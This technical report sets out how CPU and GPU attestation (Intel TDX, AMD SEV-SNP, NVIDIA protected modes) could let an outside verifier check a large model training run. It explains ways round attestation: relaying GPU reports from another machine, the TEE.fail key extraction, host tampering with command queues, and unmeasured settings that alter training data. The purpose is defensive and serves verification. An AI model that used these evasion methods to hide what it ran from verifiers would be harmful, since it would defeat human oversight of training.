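### The modes compared

The table covers NVIDIA's four main options. The driver versions are the earliest that NVIDIA has reported as working, except the one for the eight-GPU B200, which a user reported.

| | H100, one GPU | H100 or H200, Protected PCIe | B200 or B300, up to eight GPUs | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
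| GPUs in one boundary | 1 | 8, plus 4 switches | Up to 8 | 72, plus 36 CPUs |
| Encrypted | CPU–GPU traffic | CPU–GPU traffic | CPU–GPU and NVLink traffic | All buses, according to announcements |
| Authenticated | CPU–GPU traffic | CPU–GPU traffic | CPU–GPU traffic; NVLink needs confirmation | Needs confirmation for each link |
| In the clear | GPU memory inside the package | GPU memory inside the package; all NVLink traffic | GPU memory inside the package | Needs confirmation for GPU memory |
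| CPU | AMD Milan or Genoa; Intel Emerald Rapids | The same, plus Intel Granite Rapids | AMD Milan or Genoa; Intel Emerald or Granite Rapids | NVIDIA Vera |
| Driver | 550 | 570 | 590 for eight B200s; NVIDIA's B300 test used 595 | Not given on the platform page |
| Functions lost | Direct transfers between GPUs; GPUDirect RDMA; pinning of existing host memory | GPUDirect RDMA; pinning of existing host memory; sharing of GPU memory between processes; profiling tools | GPUDirect RDMA and pinning of existing host memory on a single B200 with driver 580; check the notes for later drivers | No list on the platform page |
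| Status | Shipped | Shipped | Shipped | Racks shipped; no public confirmation of a protected rack in use |

For the hypothetical run, the developer should use the eight-GPU Blackwell mode. It protects the NVLink traffic that Protected PCIe leaves unprotected, and more people have used it than the rack-wide Rubin mode. The developer would still need NVIDIA's answers about authentication and key replacement before starting.

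The verifier should read the mode from each GPU's signed report rather than infer it from the GPU working. In full protected mode, the driver refuses to run programs until someone sets a "GPU-ready" flag. NVIDIA's software can set the flag after successful attestation, but a user inside the CVM can also set it by hand, so the check protects a careful tenant but gives an outside verifier very little assurance. In developer-tools mode the flag is already set, but the GPU's report identifies that mode and attestation fails.

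### What the training software loses

Protection disables several features that training programs use to run faster. The most serious loss is GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card copy data straight into or out of GPU memory. It does not work in any of the modes covered by the driver 580 release notes, so gradients travelling between servers must pass through the CPU. This may be the largest slowdown from protecting a multi-server job.

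Programs also cannot pin host memory that they have already allocated, a common way to speed up transfers to the GPU. They cannot use the standard function for timing GPU work or NVIDIA's service for sharing one GPU among several processes. Protected PCIe also supports only one GPU communication library, NVIDIA's NCCL, and prevents a process from directly opening GPU memory that belongs to another. Most large training programs already use NCCL for their all-reduces, so the memory restriction is more likely to cause them problems.

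NVIDIA advertises confidential computing as requiring no code changes, but the FAQ on the same page limits this to "many supported workloads". NVIDIA's B300 test used modified libraries. One of them, FlashInfer, normally times several versions of a GPU routine and picks the fastest. The usual timer is unavailable in protected mode, so FlashInfer's developers had to read a different clock on the GPU. Two versions of a routine may round differently, so a developer who wants a repeatable run should fix the choice in advance.

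Protected modes also limit the choice of software versions. With driver 580, they do not support the compatibility features that normally let a program built with one version of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming toolkit, run with a driver released for another. Changing the driver may therefore mean rebuilding the whole software image, which would change its measurement.

Firmware updates can be difficult to undo. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* notes that a Hopper server running firmware 1.8.0 or later cannot return to version 1.7.1 or earlier. The developer should choose the firmware, driver and toolkit versions together, test them on a few servers and keep them unchanged until the run ends. A security flaw discovered during the run might still force an update, so the certificate must be able to record one.

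### Renting protected GPUs

Cloud companies first offered confidential computing on single GPUs. Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud both rent confidential virtual machines with one H100, which is enough to try out attestation but not to carry out the hypothetical run.

Larger systems are becoming available. The October 2026 announcement extended Google Cloud's support to A4X Max, which uses racks of 72 Blackwell GPUs. It also listed CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure, Nebius and Nscale as supporting NVIDIA's confidential computing, but did not specify how many GPUs each would protect for one customer. Corvex's B200 deployment appears to use eight-GPU servers.

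A supplier on such a list may only be planning to offer the service. In October 2026, CoreWeave announced that it "intends" to offer the Rubin generation's protection across CPUs, GPUs and NVLink. It expected to receive eight-GPU Rubin servers in the last quarter of 2026 and to begin with a selection of bare-metal machines. According to NVIDIA, Oracle has made Vera Rubin NVL72 racks generally available and plans to add the eight-GPU version. That does not establish which protected modes a customer can turn on.

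The developer should therefore ask a cloud provider for 128 servers at once, all in the same mode and with the same firmware, and for permission to share the servers' attestation evidence with an outsider. None of the providers' announcements describes a protected training job of that size. Commercial training already runs at a much larger scale. NVIDIA states that OpenAI trained and served its GPT-6 Astra model on an Oracle system with more than 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, nearly 100 times as many as in the hypothetical run. Protecting that many GPUs in groups of eight would produce at least 12,500 CPU quotes.

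NVIDIA's customer examples mostly involve running finished models. Apple plans to use the technology for requests it processes on its servers, and the speech company Deepgram uses it to protect its model and its customers' audio. These projects do not have to prove to an outsider what happened at every step over several months.

### Other makers' accelerators

AMD's server processors can protect the CVM that controls NVIDIA GPUs, but that protection does not extend to AMD's own GPUs. According to VentureBeat, NVIDIA builds confidential computing into each component, while AMD prioritizes open standards for connecting chips in its Helios rack. Open standards may make it easier to combine equipment from different suppliers, but they do not by themselves give a verifier signed evidence about a GPU.

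A developer considering AMD's GPUs, Google's TPUs or another accelerator should look for the features that make NVIDIA's evidence usable, which are signed reports from each chip, a certificate chain, published reference values and authenticated links between chips. A general statement that the cloud service encrypts data would not meet any of these requirements.

Without device-level attestation, the developer could fall back on the sampling method of *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, in which an attested CPU rechecks part of the accelerator's work. Rounding differences would again complicate the comparison.

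## Collecting and checking the evidence from one server

The hypothetical run uses 128 identical servers, and the verifier needs the same kinds of evidence from each, so this section describes the procedure for one. Each server has Intel processors with TDX, one CVM and eight B200 GPUs. Its evidence consists of one CPU quote, eight GPU reports, the certificates behind them, and some proof that the quote and reports all concern the same machine. Intel and NVIDIA document the quote and reports fairly well but offer much less on that proof, and the developer will probably have to build part of it.

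In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed public account of how NVIDIA's protected mode starts up. They pieced it together from NVIDIA's patents, its open-source driver code and messages they intercepted. They tested a single H100 attached to a CVM on an AMD server, so some details may differ on a B200.

### Starting the virtual machine and the GPUs

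The host loads the CVM's initial contents into memory. Intel's TDX module, a small program that runs on the CPU out of the host's reach, hashes them as they load. As the CVM boots, its software hashes each new component and adds the result to a running measurement:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ x)

Here R is a register, H is a hash function, x is the hash of the new component, and ‖ joins two strings. Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a value of its choice. If the final value matches the expected one, the expected components loaded in the expected order.

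The GPUs go through a similar process. On the H100, a processor called the FSP starts from code built into the chip. It checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware for another processor, the GSP, which then controls the GPU. The driver inside the CVM supplies this firmware through memory that the host can alter, but altered firmware would fail the signature check. According to NVIDIA, hardware then prevents any change to the firmware until the next reset.

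The GPU also blocks most access from the host. Gu and colleagues read every address in a 16 MB window of the H100's control registers. In the ordinary mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a nonzero value, compared with 0.02% in the protected mode. NVIDIA does not document the 1,042 locations that remained readable, so the researchers could not tell whether any of them matters.

### An encrypted session with each GPU

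The driver opens a session with each GPU using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard that lets a device prove its identity, report its measurements and agree on encryption keys. The driver and the GPU exchange messages to establish a shared master secret, which an eavesdropper cannot work out from the messages. They then derive separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic.

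Gu and colleagues list 44 such keys on the H100. Six protect traffic with the GSP, and six protect traffic with SEC2, a security processor that checks signed commands. The other 32 belong to the eight copy engines that move data in and out. Each engine has four keys, one per direction for the driver and one per direction for ordinary programs. A server with eight GPUs has eight master secrets, so a key from one session does not work in another.

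The driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GSP, but the host can read and change the markers that record the position in the command queue. An attacker who altered the markers could repeat, skip or reorder commands. Gu and colleagues describe this as a possible partial loss of integrity and reported it to NVIDIA. It matters more to a verifier of a training claim than the leaks of timing and message size that they also found, because those leaks reveal information without changing the computation.

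### The fields of the CPU quote

A CPU quote contains the measurements of the CVM, the state of the processor's security software and a field that the CVM's software can fill. The most convenient guide to a TDX quote is *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a working draft by employees of Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA. It proposes a common format for the results of checking a TDX quote and NVIDIA GPU reports together in Microsoft's Azure cloud.

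| Field in the TDX quote | Size | What it holds | What the verifier expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRTD | 48 bytes | Hash of the CVM's initial contents | The published value for the image |
| RTMR0 to RTMR3 | 48 bytes each | Running measurements of what loaded later | Values recomputed from the published components |
| MRSEAM | 48 bytes | Measurement of the TDX module | A value from Intel |
| TEE_TCB_SVN | 16 bytes | Security version numbers of the TDX software | At least the agreed minimum |
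| TD attributes | 8 bytes | Settings, including debug mode | Debug off |
| MRCONFIGID, MROWNER, MROWNERCONFIG | 48 bytes each | Identifiers for the configuration and the owner | The agreed values, often all zeros |
| Report data | 64 bytes | Anything the software in the CVM chooses | A hash that ties the evidence together |

The debug setting is critical because the host can read the CVM's private memory in debug mode, even if every measurement matches.

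Intel supplies the reference values for the TDX module. Whoever builds the CVM's image (in a training claim, the developer) must supply the values for its contents. AMD's equivalent of TDX, SEV-SNP, is similar. According to the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an AMD report binds the launch measurement to data chosen by the software inside the virtual machine, and the machine's owner can commit to the expected measurement before launch.

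### The fields of the GPU report

NVIDIA burns a device identity key into each GPU at manufacture. The GPU combines a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a separate attestation key, which signs the reports. The identity key signs the attestation key's certificate. Because the attestation key depends on the firmware, a GPU that started different firmware would normally derive a different one.

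The verifier's software collects a chain of five certificates. It gets the attestation and device identity certificates from the GPU, and the provisioner, model and root certificates from the driver. It then replaces the root certificate with its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.

The report mainly contains 64 measurement records and a block of data that identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU board. Each record holds a hash of some component, such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. The signature also covers the requester's nonce.

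A verifier usually works with a list of results that checking software extracts from the report. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* defines these results, which include the GPU's model and unique identifier, the two version numbers, and whether secure boot is on, debugging is off, the nonce matches and the measurements agree with the reference values. An optional entry lists each GPU's connections to the NVSwitch chips. Under Protected PCIe, the verifier also needs a report from each of the four switches, and it could compare the switches' identities with this entry to find any GPU connected to an unattested switch. On the B200, encrypted NVLink should make the switches less important, but the developer should ask NVIDIA whether they still need checking.

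Despite their name, NVIDIA's "driver" measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, not the driver itself, which runs on the CPU. This explanation comes from a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, where a user had loaded a modified version of the driver's kernel module and found that the GPU still passed attestation.

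The driver holds the session keys, so a modified driver could leak them to the host or send the GPU a different batch from the one the training program hashed. The GPU's report would not change in either case, so the driver has to be part of the CVM image, where the CPU's measurements can cover it.

### Reference values and revocation

NVIDIA publishes the GPU's reference values in signed files called reference integrity manifests. The verifier reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the report and downloads the manifest for each version from NVIDIA. It checks the signatures on the manifests, which have their own certificate chain, and compares each measurement with the values the manifests allow.

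The verifier picks the manifest for the firmware's version, so old firmware could still match its old manifest. The verifier therefore needs its own minimum version. For example, NVIDIA's notes for driver 580 require VBIOS 96.00.D9 or later for single H100 and H200 GPUs.

An outsider cannot easily find out what the reference values represent. The forum user asked whether anyone could reproduce the driver measurements without a GPU, but got no answer in the thread. Census Labs, a security company that tested Intel TDX with NVIDIA's attestation service, found that the main steps worked but that the firmware at the base of the system could not be independently checked. A match therefore shows only that the GPU runs firmware that NVIDIA approved.

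The verifier also queries NVIDIA's certificate status service to check whether NVIDIA has revoked any certificate in either chain. The response includes a nonce, so an operator cannot replay an old "good" response. If NVIDIA has put a certificate on hold, the result includes a warning, and the verifier should decide in advance whether to treat this as a failure.

NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service performs all these GPU checks and returns a signed result. A similar service from Intel (2026) accepts evidence from the CPU and up to eight GPUs in one request, which suits a server of this type. Intel's service checks the CPU quote, forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA and includes NVIDIA's signed result in its own. The 128 servers would need one request each.

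In a post, NVIDIA says its service verifies the GPU report together with the CPU's measurements. But Intel says NVIDIA's service checks only the GPU evidence, and NVIDIA's own list of GPU results has no entry for a CPU measurement. Until NVIDIA clarifies this, the verifier should assume that a successful GPU result leaves the CPU unchecked.

The verifier can also run the checks on its own computers, using NVIDIA's software or Intel's local option. It then doesn't have to trust a remote service's answer, and an outage has less effect. The checks still require manifests and certificate status from NVIDIA, so NVIDIA still decides what counts as genuine.

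For a training certificate, the local method is preferable. Somebody may want to examine the training certificate years later, when the certificates behind the manifests may have expired. Those in Intel's sample result expire in late 2027. The developer should therefore store the reports, manifests and revocation replies with the result, along with a trusted timestamp showing that every certificate was valid when the server ran.

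### Tying the GPUs to the virtual machine

All nine statements can be genuine even if they don't all describe the same machine. Software in the CVM could forward the verifier's nonce to another server and return eight fresh, correctly signed reports from GPUs that the job doesn't use.

In 2025, researchers used this weakness in an attack called TEE.fail. They first extracted a signing key from the CPU. According to the news report *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, NVIDIA's GPU reports do not identify the virtual machine that uses the GPU, and the researchers used a valid report from another GPU they controlled. SecurityWeek quotes them as explaining that NVIDIA's protection relies on the confidential virtual machine (CVM) as its trust anchor, so breaking the CVM also breaks the GPU's attestation.

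Intel's client collects the CPU and GPU evidence independently, and its documentation allows the GPU to be "local or remote". The signed token that combines the two results therefore shows that both pieces of evidence passed, but not that they came from the same server.

The developer could close most of the gap by making each piece of evidence depend on the others:

1. The verifier sends a nonce, N.
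2. The software in the CVM generates a key pair with the public key K and computes n = H(N ‖ K).
3. The driver requests a report containing n from each GPU. The software collects the eight reports, R₁ to R₈, and the public keys with which the GPUs authenticated their SPDM sessions, A₁ to A₈.
4. The software requests a CPU quote with H(N ‖ K ‖ A₁ ‖ R₁ ‖ … ‖ A₈ ‖ R₈) in the report-data field.
5. The verifier recomputes both hashes and checks that each key Aᵢ also verifies the report Rᵢ.

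The value n prevents the operator from reusing reports that the GPUs made for another CVM. The hash in the quote shows that this CVM's software accepted exactly these eight reports. Comparing the keys catches a fake device that runs the encrypted session itself and forwards only the request for a report to a genuine GPU. K can then be the signing key for records during the run, so that those records can be traced to the same server and GPUs.

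*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that already does part of this. The system, which is for renting machines from untrusted owners, puts the NVIDIA report and information about the server into the user-data field of the TDX quote. The field holds only 64 bytes, so in practice it has to contain a hash of the report. Comparing the session keys is harder. The developer should ask NVIDIA whether the driver already makes this comparison and whether other software can read the keys.

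The scheme depends on the CVM running unmodified software. A modified program could accept reports from another server and put their hash in the quote, but its measurement would differ from the published value. The scheme does not protect against an attacker who has extracted the CPU's signing key, because they could forge the whole quote.

The scheme also doesn't show where the GPUs are. In principle, the host could pass the encrypted traffic to a GPU in another building. That GPU would hold the session keys and do the work, so the training claim would still be true. Verifying location requires other evidence, such as the TPM link proposed by Rezabek and colleagues.

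Of the GPU results defined in NVIDIA's current documentation, a CVM could use only the nonce to mark a report as its own, and none of the results names a virtual machine or a session. The draft by Kostal and colleagues adds an optional entry showing whether all the components are "provably bound to each other" (true, false or unknown), but its definition of the entry doesn't include a test for this. The draft also has entries for the public key that verifies the GPU's report and for the purpose of the check. Recording the purpose matters because a GPU can also produce evidence through a management channel, which an operator might otherwise present as coming from a protected session.

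But the draft's assumptions do not fit a training server. It assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over NVLink, but eight GPUs training one model share such data many times per step. It also assumes that the set of GPUs stays fixed after the check. Anyone using the format for training would have to extend it.

### The checks in order

The verifier can now check the evidence from one server. Each check relies on the ones above it, so if one fails, the results of those below it are meaningless.

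| Check | What a pass requires | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | One CPU quote and eight GPU reports with eight different device identifiers | Seven reports, or the same GPU twice |
| Freshness | The expected nonce in every report and the expected hash in the quote | A stale nonce, which may indicate an old report |
| Certificates | Chains that end at the verifier's own copies of the Intel and NVIDIA roots, with no revocations | A status of "revoked", "expired" or "unknown" |
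| Signatures | Valid signatures on the quote, the reports and the manifests | Altered evidence, or a key that belongs to another device |
| Debugging | Debug off on the CPU and every GPU; secure boot on | Debug "enabled", even if all measurements match |
| Mode | The agreed protection mode on every GPU | Developer-tools mode, or Protected PCIe in place of encrypted NVLink |
| Versions | Firmware and drivers at or above the agreed minimum | Genuine but outdated firmware |
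| GPU measurements | All records within the values allowed by the manifests | A list of mismatched records, or no manifest for that version |
| CVM measurements | The published values for the software image | An unknown image or a modified driver |
| Binding | Matching hashes and session keys | Valid reports from GPUs in another machine |

A single pass-or-fail result can hide some of these failures. NVIDIA's overall result covers only the GPUs in the request, so an eight-GPU server could pass with valid reports from only seven GPUs. In the sample result published by Kostal and colleagues, the overall status and the CPU's status are both "affirming", although the CPU's security software is marked "OutOfDate" and two Intel security advisories apply to it. The sample is only an illustration, but it shows that the format allows this combination.

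The verifier should also ignore what the host reports about the GPU's mode. A reply in another forum thread, *Broken GPU state query failure in AMD + H100*, pointed out that the host is untrusted and that users should check the mode from inside the CVM.

Attestation can fail even when nobody has tampered with the server. On some Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA's diagnostics permanently disable any faulty memory channel they find, which changes the GPU's measurements. According to NVIDIA, drivers older than 550.127.05 report this as a mismatch. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists a mismatch in record 9 as a known problem that Google and NVIDIA are working to fix. In *H200 Confidential Compute Fully Supported?*, a forum user found a report that NVIDIA's service had no manifest for one H200 VBIOS version. Intel warns that a nonce can also expire if NVIDIA responds slowly.

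The hypothetical run uses 1,024 GPUs, so it will probably encounter such problems. The developer and the verifier should agree beforehand to keep any server that fails a check out of the job until it passes, and should agree which failures the developer must explain. Otherwise the verifier will face pressure to excuse a mismatch in the middle of an expensive run.

NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, which suits a customer who wants to release a secret to a new CVM. For a run of several months, it is better to attest the GPUs again from time to time, as a reply in the forum thread on mode checks advises. Repeating the check with each hourly checkpoint would produce 24,576 GPU reports a day across the run. The reports are small, but NVIDIA's remote service may limit the number of requests, which is another reason to verify locally.

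### What the GPU report omits

The 64 measurement records cover the GPU's firmware and settings but not the training program, which is the most important omission. The records would therefore be the same whichever model the GPU was training.

The verifier has to use the CPU's evidence to infer what the GPU is running. The CPU quote identifies the software in the CVM, including the driver and the training program. The driver shares its session keys only with the attested GPU, and the GPU should accept work only from a holder of those keys. If all of this holds, the GPU runs what the measured software sends it. The CVM's image therefore needs as much scrutiny as the GPU.

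Researchers have not fully checked the link between the training program and the GPU. Programs and data reach the GPU through CUDA, and Gu and colleagues could not determine how NVIDIA protects this path because the relevant software is closed source. They describe how it ought to work, with encryption for large transfers and signed commands for starting programs, but label this as speculation. A developer relying on the report for a training claim should ask NVIDIA to document the path or let an independent laboratory examine it.

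## Fixing the software that the evidence covers

The training claim concerns a program that starts after the firmware, the operating system and the GPU driver are running, but the processor's own measurement usually covers only the earliest code. *SNPGuard* (2024), which describes a tool for attesting AMD virtual machines, notes that the launch measurement normally covers only the guest firmware, the first code to run inside the CVM. Whoever builds the CVM has to extend the evidence to everything that loads afterwards.

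On each server of the hypothetical run, the software loads in this order:

1. The virtual firmware starts and looks for an operating system.
2. It loads the Linux kernel, the kernel's command line (a string of start-up settings) and the initial RAM disk, a small temporary file system.
3. A program on the RAM disk opens the main disk, which holds the GPU driver, CUDA and the other system libraries.
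4. The system starts a container, a package that holds the training program and its own libraries.
5. The training program reads its configuration and random seeds, and begins work.

A stage can fix the next one either by containing its hash and refusing to load anything else, or by adding the hash of whatever it finds to a running measurement before loading it. The first method suits the code, which the developer can settle before the run. The second suits settings that may change at a restart, because the verifier can see the change and decide whether to accept it.

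### What Intel and AMD processors record

Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents* lists what each Intel TDX register holds on its machines. MRTD holds the measurement of the virtual firmware, and software inside the CVM has to add the other measurements to the four run-time registers (RTMRs). RTMR0 covers the firmware's configuration, RTMR1 the boot loader, and RTMR2 the kernel and its command line. RTMR3 is left for the customer.

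Other suppliers fill the registers differently. In the *Attestation Report* documentation from enclaive, a confidential computing company, the kernel, its boot parameters and the initial RAM disk all go into RTMR1. The verifier therefore needs the supplier's layout and an ordered log of what the software added to recompute the values.

Since Linux 6.16, a program in the CVM can extend any of the four registers by writing a 48-byte hash to a special file (Linux kernel documentation, 2025). The quote's MROWNERCONFIG field, which is fixed at launch, can also hold a 48-byte hash. The developer could put the hash of the run's configuration file there, and the training software could start only if its configuration file matches that hash.

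AMD SEV-SNP has a single launch measurement and no equivalent of the run-time registers. On Google's machines, the measurement covers the virtual firmware, the layout of a few special memory pages and the starting state of each virtual processor. Two CVMs with the same software but different numbers of virtual processors therefore have different measurements.

Measured direct boot extends the AMD measurement to cover the kernel. KVM Forum's *Securing Linux VM Boot with AMD SEV Measurement* describes the original design. QEMU, the host program that creates the virtual machine, loads the firmware into the CVM's memory with a table of hashes for the kernel, the initial RAM disk and the command line. The processor measures the firmware and the table. The firmware then fetches the kernel from the host and checks its hash against the table. If the host changes a hash in the table, or installs firmware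 that skips the check, the launch measurement changes. If the host supplies the right table and the wrong kernel, the measurement is correct but the firmware detects the mismatch. A later QEMU change, *i386/sev*, made the technique available on SEV-SNP.

Another option is a virtual TPM, a software version of the security component that Rezabek and colleagues use. It can hold measurements of the later stages, but Google Cloud notes that software, not hardware, attests to them. Google also leaves the firmware binary out of the first of these measurements so that routine firmware changes don't disrupt attestation. This is convenient for ordinary customers, but a training claim should rely on a virtual TPM only if the TPM's own code runs inside the CVM, where the launch measurement covers it.

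| Link | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual firmware | TDX module, into MRTD | Processor, into the launch measurement |
| Hardware tables and Secure Boot settings | Firmware, into RTMR0 | Firmware has to check them |
| Kernel and command line | Boot software, into RTMR1 or RTMR2 | Processor, if the launch includes their hashes |
| Initial RAM disk | Boot software; the register varies | Processor, if the launch includes its hash |
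| Main disk, with driver and libraries | Initial RAM disk checks a hash that it contains | The same |
| Container and training program | The main disk's hash, or an entry in RTMR3 | The main disk's hash, or the report-data field |
| Configuration and seeds | MROWNERCONFIG or RTMR3 | The main disk's hash, or the report-data field |

### From the RAM disk to the training program

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a complete chain of measurements and checks in production. The system runs language models on users' messages, for example to summarise them, and uses AMD processors with H100 GPUs. Its launch measurement covers the firmware, the kernel, its command line and the initial RAM disk. The RAM disk contains a hash of the main disk and checks the disk against it. Software on the main disk then attests the GPU, compares its firmware with a fixed list of versions and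 shuts the CVM down if the check fails. An attestation agent checks each container and adds the container's evidence to every attestation.

The GPU step would make NVIDIA's "GPU-ready" flag more useful for a training claim. If the measured image sets the flag only after a successful check, and nobody can log in, the verifier can infer from the image's measurement that the GPUs passed.

The kernel has to check the main disk on every read, because the host stores the disk and could serve different bytes after the initial RAM disk had hashed it all at start-up. These checks use a hash tree. To make the tree, the builder divides the disk into blocks of 4,096 bytes and hashes each one. It then packs the 32-byte hashes into new blocks, 128 to a block, hashes those, and repeats until a single root hash remains. A 40 GB disk would have about 9.8 million blocks, with four levels of hashes above them.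 Whenever the kernel reads a block, it checks the path from that block to the root, which takes at most five hashes, and the read fails if the host has changed a single byte.

The initial RAM disk contains the root hash, so changing one character of the training program changes the root hash, and therefore the RAM disk and its measurement.

The GPU driver belongs on the same disk. NVIDIA recommends that the kernel inside the CVM check the signature of every driver it loads, but this check would accept any driver NVIDIA has signed, including old ones with known flaws. The hash tree accepts only one version. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA typically bundles the GPU's system firmware with the driver, so fixing the driver version also fixes most of the firmware.

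### An approved program with an unmeasured setting

The chain can be complete and still not cover an input that the program reads after it starts. Suppose an auditor has read and approved the hypothetical run's training program. The program draws from the dataset's four parts in proportions set by an environment variable, a named setting that the system passes to programs. The auditor saw the default proportions of 70% web pages, 20% computer code, 7% books and 3% medical text. The verifier has the hashes of the image and the dataset.

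At launch, the developer changes the proportions to 67, 20, 7 and 6 percent. Of the 6 trillion tokens, 360 billion now come from medical text instead of 180 billion, so the model reads all of the medical text twice and reads 180 billion fewer tokens of web pages. Every measurement still matches and every GPU report is genuine. The program does what its source code allows, but the developer has trained a different model from the one the auditor expected.

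The program should accept settings only from a configuration file. It should load the file into protected memory, hash that copy, extend RTMR3 with the hash and then read its settings from the same copy. The verifier can then request the file and check it against RTMR3. The file should also hold one master seed, from which each GPU derives its own seed as H(master seed ‖ GPU number), so a single entry covers the randomness of all 1,024 GPUs.

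On AMD, the software can include the file's hash in the report-data field, alongside the items that tie the GPUs to the CVM. This is slightly weaker than recording the hash in a TDX register, where the software cannot remove an entry. The software fills in the report-data field anew for each report, so an attacker who took over the program partway through the run could leave the hash out.

Real systems have had gaps of this kind. The security company Trail of Bits reviewed Meta's system before launch, and the resulting report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 issues, eight of them high severity. The CVM loaded some settings from the host after the measurement, so a malicious setting could have made it run other code. The launch measurement also left out the tables that describe the machine's hardware to the operating system, and false tables could have exposed protected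 memory. In both cases, attestation would still have succeeded. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), Meta now restricts the characters that settings may contain and rejects dangerous settings, and its boot loader verifies the hardware tables.

Two smaller findings also apply to training. Meta's hash for a folder of private files combined their contents in alphabetical order of file name but left out the names. Someone could therefore have renamed the files without changing the hash, as long as the contents stayed in the same order. In a training job, a data list that the program was supposed to ignore could take the name of one that it reads. The hash should cover an archive that includes names and folders. The servers also loaded model weights in Python's pickle format, which can contain code that runs when a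 program loads the file. A training server that restored such a checkpoint could run unmeasured code. Formats that hold only numbers avoid this problem, which Meta has since resolved.

### Recording components automatically

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) presents a system that collects these records with little change to the training code. The system runs in a container beside the job and connects to Kubeflow, an open-source tool that schedules the stages of machine learning work. It hashes all of each stage's inputs and outputs, including the dataset, the configuration and the framework. A separate service collects and checks TDX measurements of the machine's software. When the stage ends, Atlas signs the hashes and system information with a key generated inside the TEE and stores the record in an append-only log. The log also holds the expected values, so a verifier can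 check each component against them. Atlas links the records from the data to the finished model.

Producing the records caused most of the training overhead, which stayed below 8% in all tests. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and caching and parallel checks cut it by up to half. Spoczynski and colleagues call these results preliminary. They tested only fine-tuning, on a version of the language model BERT and on a model that ranks search results. Atlas does not cover GPU attestation, and they leave training across several machines to future work, so the 8% figure is weak evidence about the overhead of a run on 1,024 GPUs.

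Atlas gets some of its information from Kubeflow, which reports when each stage started and what it used. If Kubeflow ran on an unprotected machine, a dishonest operator could feed it false events. For the hypothetical run, the training program should therefore hash its own inputs, and a scheduler's reports should serve only as a cross-check.

### One sealed image or signed updates

With a sealed image, the developer fixes all the software before the run, and nobody can change it during the run. The verifier compares 128 CPU quotes with the same expected values. An engineer who wants to change a line of code has to stop the job and attest the servers again. This is a problem because a run lasts for months, and in that time somebody may find a security flaw or a bug that ruins the training.

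Signed updates are more flexible. The image contains a public key and accepts new software if the matching private key has signed it. But if the developer holds the private key, the measurement shows only that the server ran some program the developer chose. The verifier would need to countersign each update, or the image would have to reject any update missing from a log that the developer doesn't control.

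Meta uses a log of this kind, kept by the internet company Cloudflare. Meta packages the operating system and the application separately so that each can change on its own schedule. It releases a new version of the base image weekly, lets approvals expire after some weeks, and publishes a list of withdrawn versions every three hours. Trail of Bits had earlier found that approvals never expired, which would have let an operator bring back an old image with a known flaw. WhatsApp also did not check which log or service an approval belonged to. In a training job, a similar mistake could admit a server running the developer's approved evaluation software.

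A sealed image is the better choice for the hypothetical run. If the developer must change it, all 128 servers should stop at a checkpoint, start the new image and attest again, and the record should contain the hashes of both images and the reason for the change. Engineers often adjust the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, during a run. The configuration can list the permitted adjustments in advance, and the program can record each one it applies.

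*Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes how the host can update the TDX module beneath a sealed image without a restart. A quote from the first day cannot show which module was running in the third month, so the hourly checks should include a new CPU quote as well as GPU reports. The verifier should also agree in advance on which module versions it will accept.

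### Building the image

A measurement identifies the finished image, but a reviewer reads source code. A reproducible build lets the reviewer check that the image came from that source, because anyone who builds the same source with the same instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical image. Ordinary builds often produce different images for trivial reasons, such as recording the date or listing files in a different order.

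Meta did not have reproducible builds when Trail of Bits examined its system. Someone compiled the boot firmware by hand and stored it in an internal folder. Changing one instruction in one program could have been enough to create a back door, and outside reviewers could not have traced the image to its source. Meta responded with an automatic build process that verifies where each binary came from. Meta is still working towards full reproducibility, which Trail of Bits regards as difficult.

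Meta's solution protects users against one dishonest employee, but in a training claim the whole company is under suspicion, and it controls its own build process. The verifier should therefore rebuild the image and compare the hashes. If that proves impractical, the developer could run the build inside an attested CVM, which would sign a statement of the hashes of the source and the resulting image. The verifier would then have to trust the build software, which is at least smaller than a training system and doesn't have to change from one run to the next.

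Neither method works for software whose source is secret, such as the closed parts of CUDA, which only NVIDIA can rebuild. The developer can record the hashes of those parts, and the verifier can check that the hashes match the files NVIDIA distributes to everyone. This would at least rule out a special version for this run.

### Remote login and access to the source

Engineers on a large run normally log in to servers to find out why training has stalled. A login would also let them replace the running program without changing the start-up measurements. The image therefore must not contain a remote login service, a debugging console or a tool that runs arbitrary commands.

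Meta went further and removed the ordinary network interfaces from its CVMs. All traffic passes through a few controlled channels, one of which carries start-up files and closes before the first user request arrives. A training server could use the same kind of start-up channel. It needs a faster network because it exchanges gradients with 127 others at every step, but it can limit its connections to those servers, the storage system and an outgoing stream of measurements such as the loss. For repairs, the image can offer a short list of fixed commands, such as restarting a failed process, and record each use in RTMR3. This will make some faults slower to diagnose, so the developer should practise on a few sealed servers before sealing all 128.

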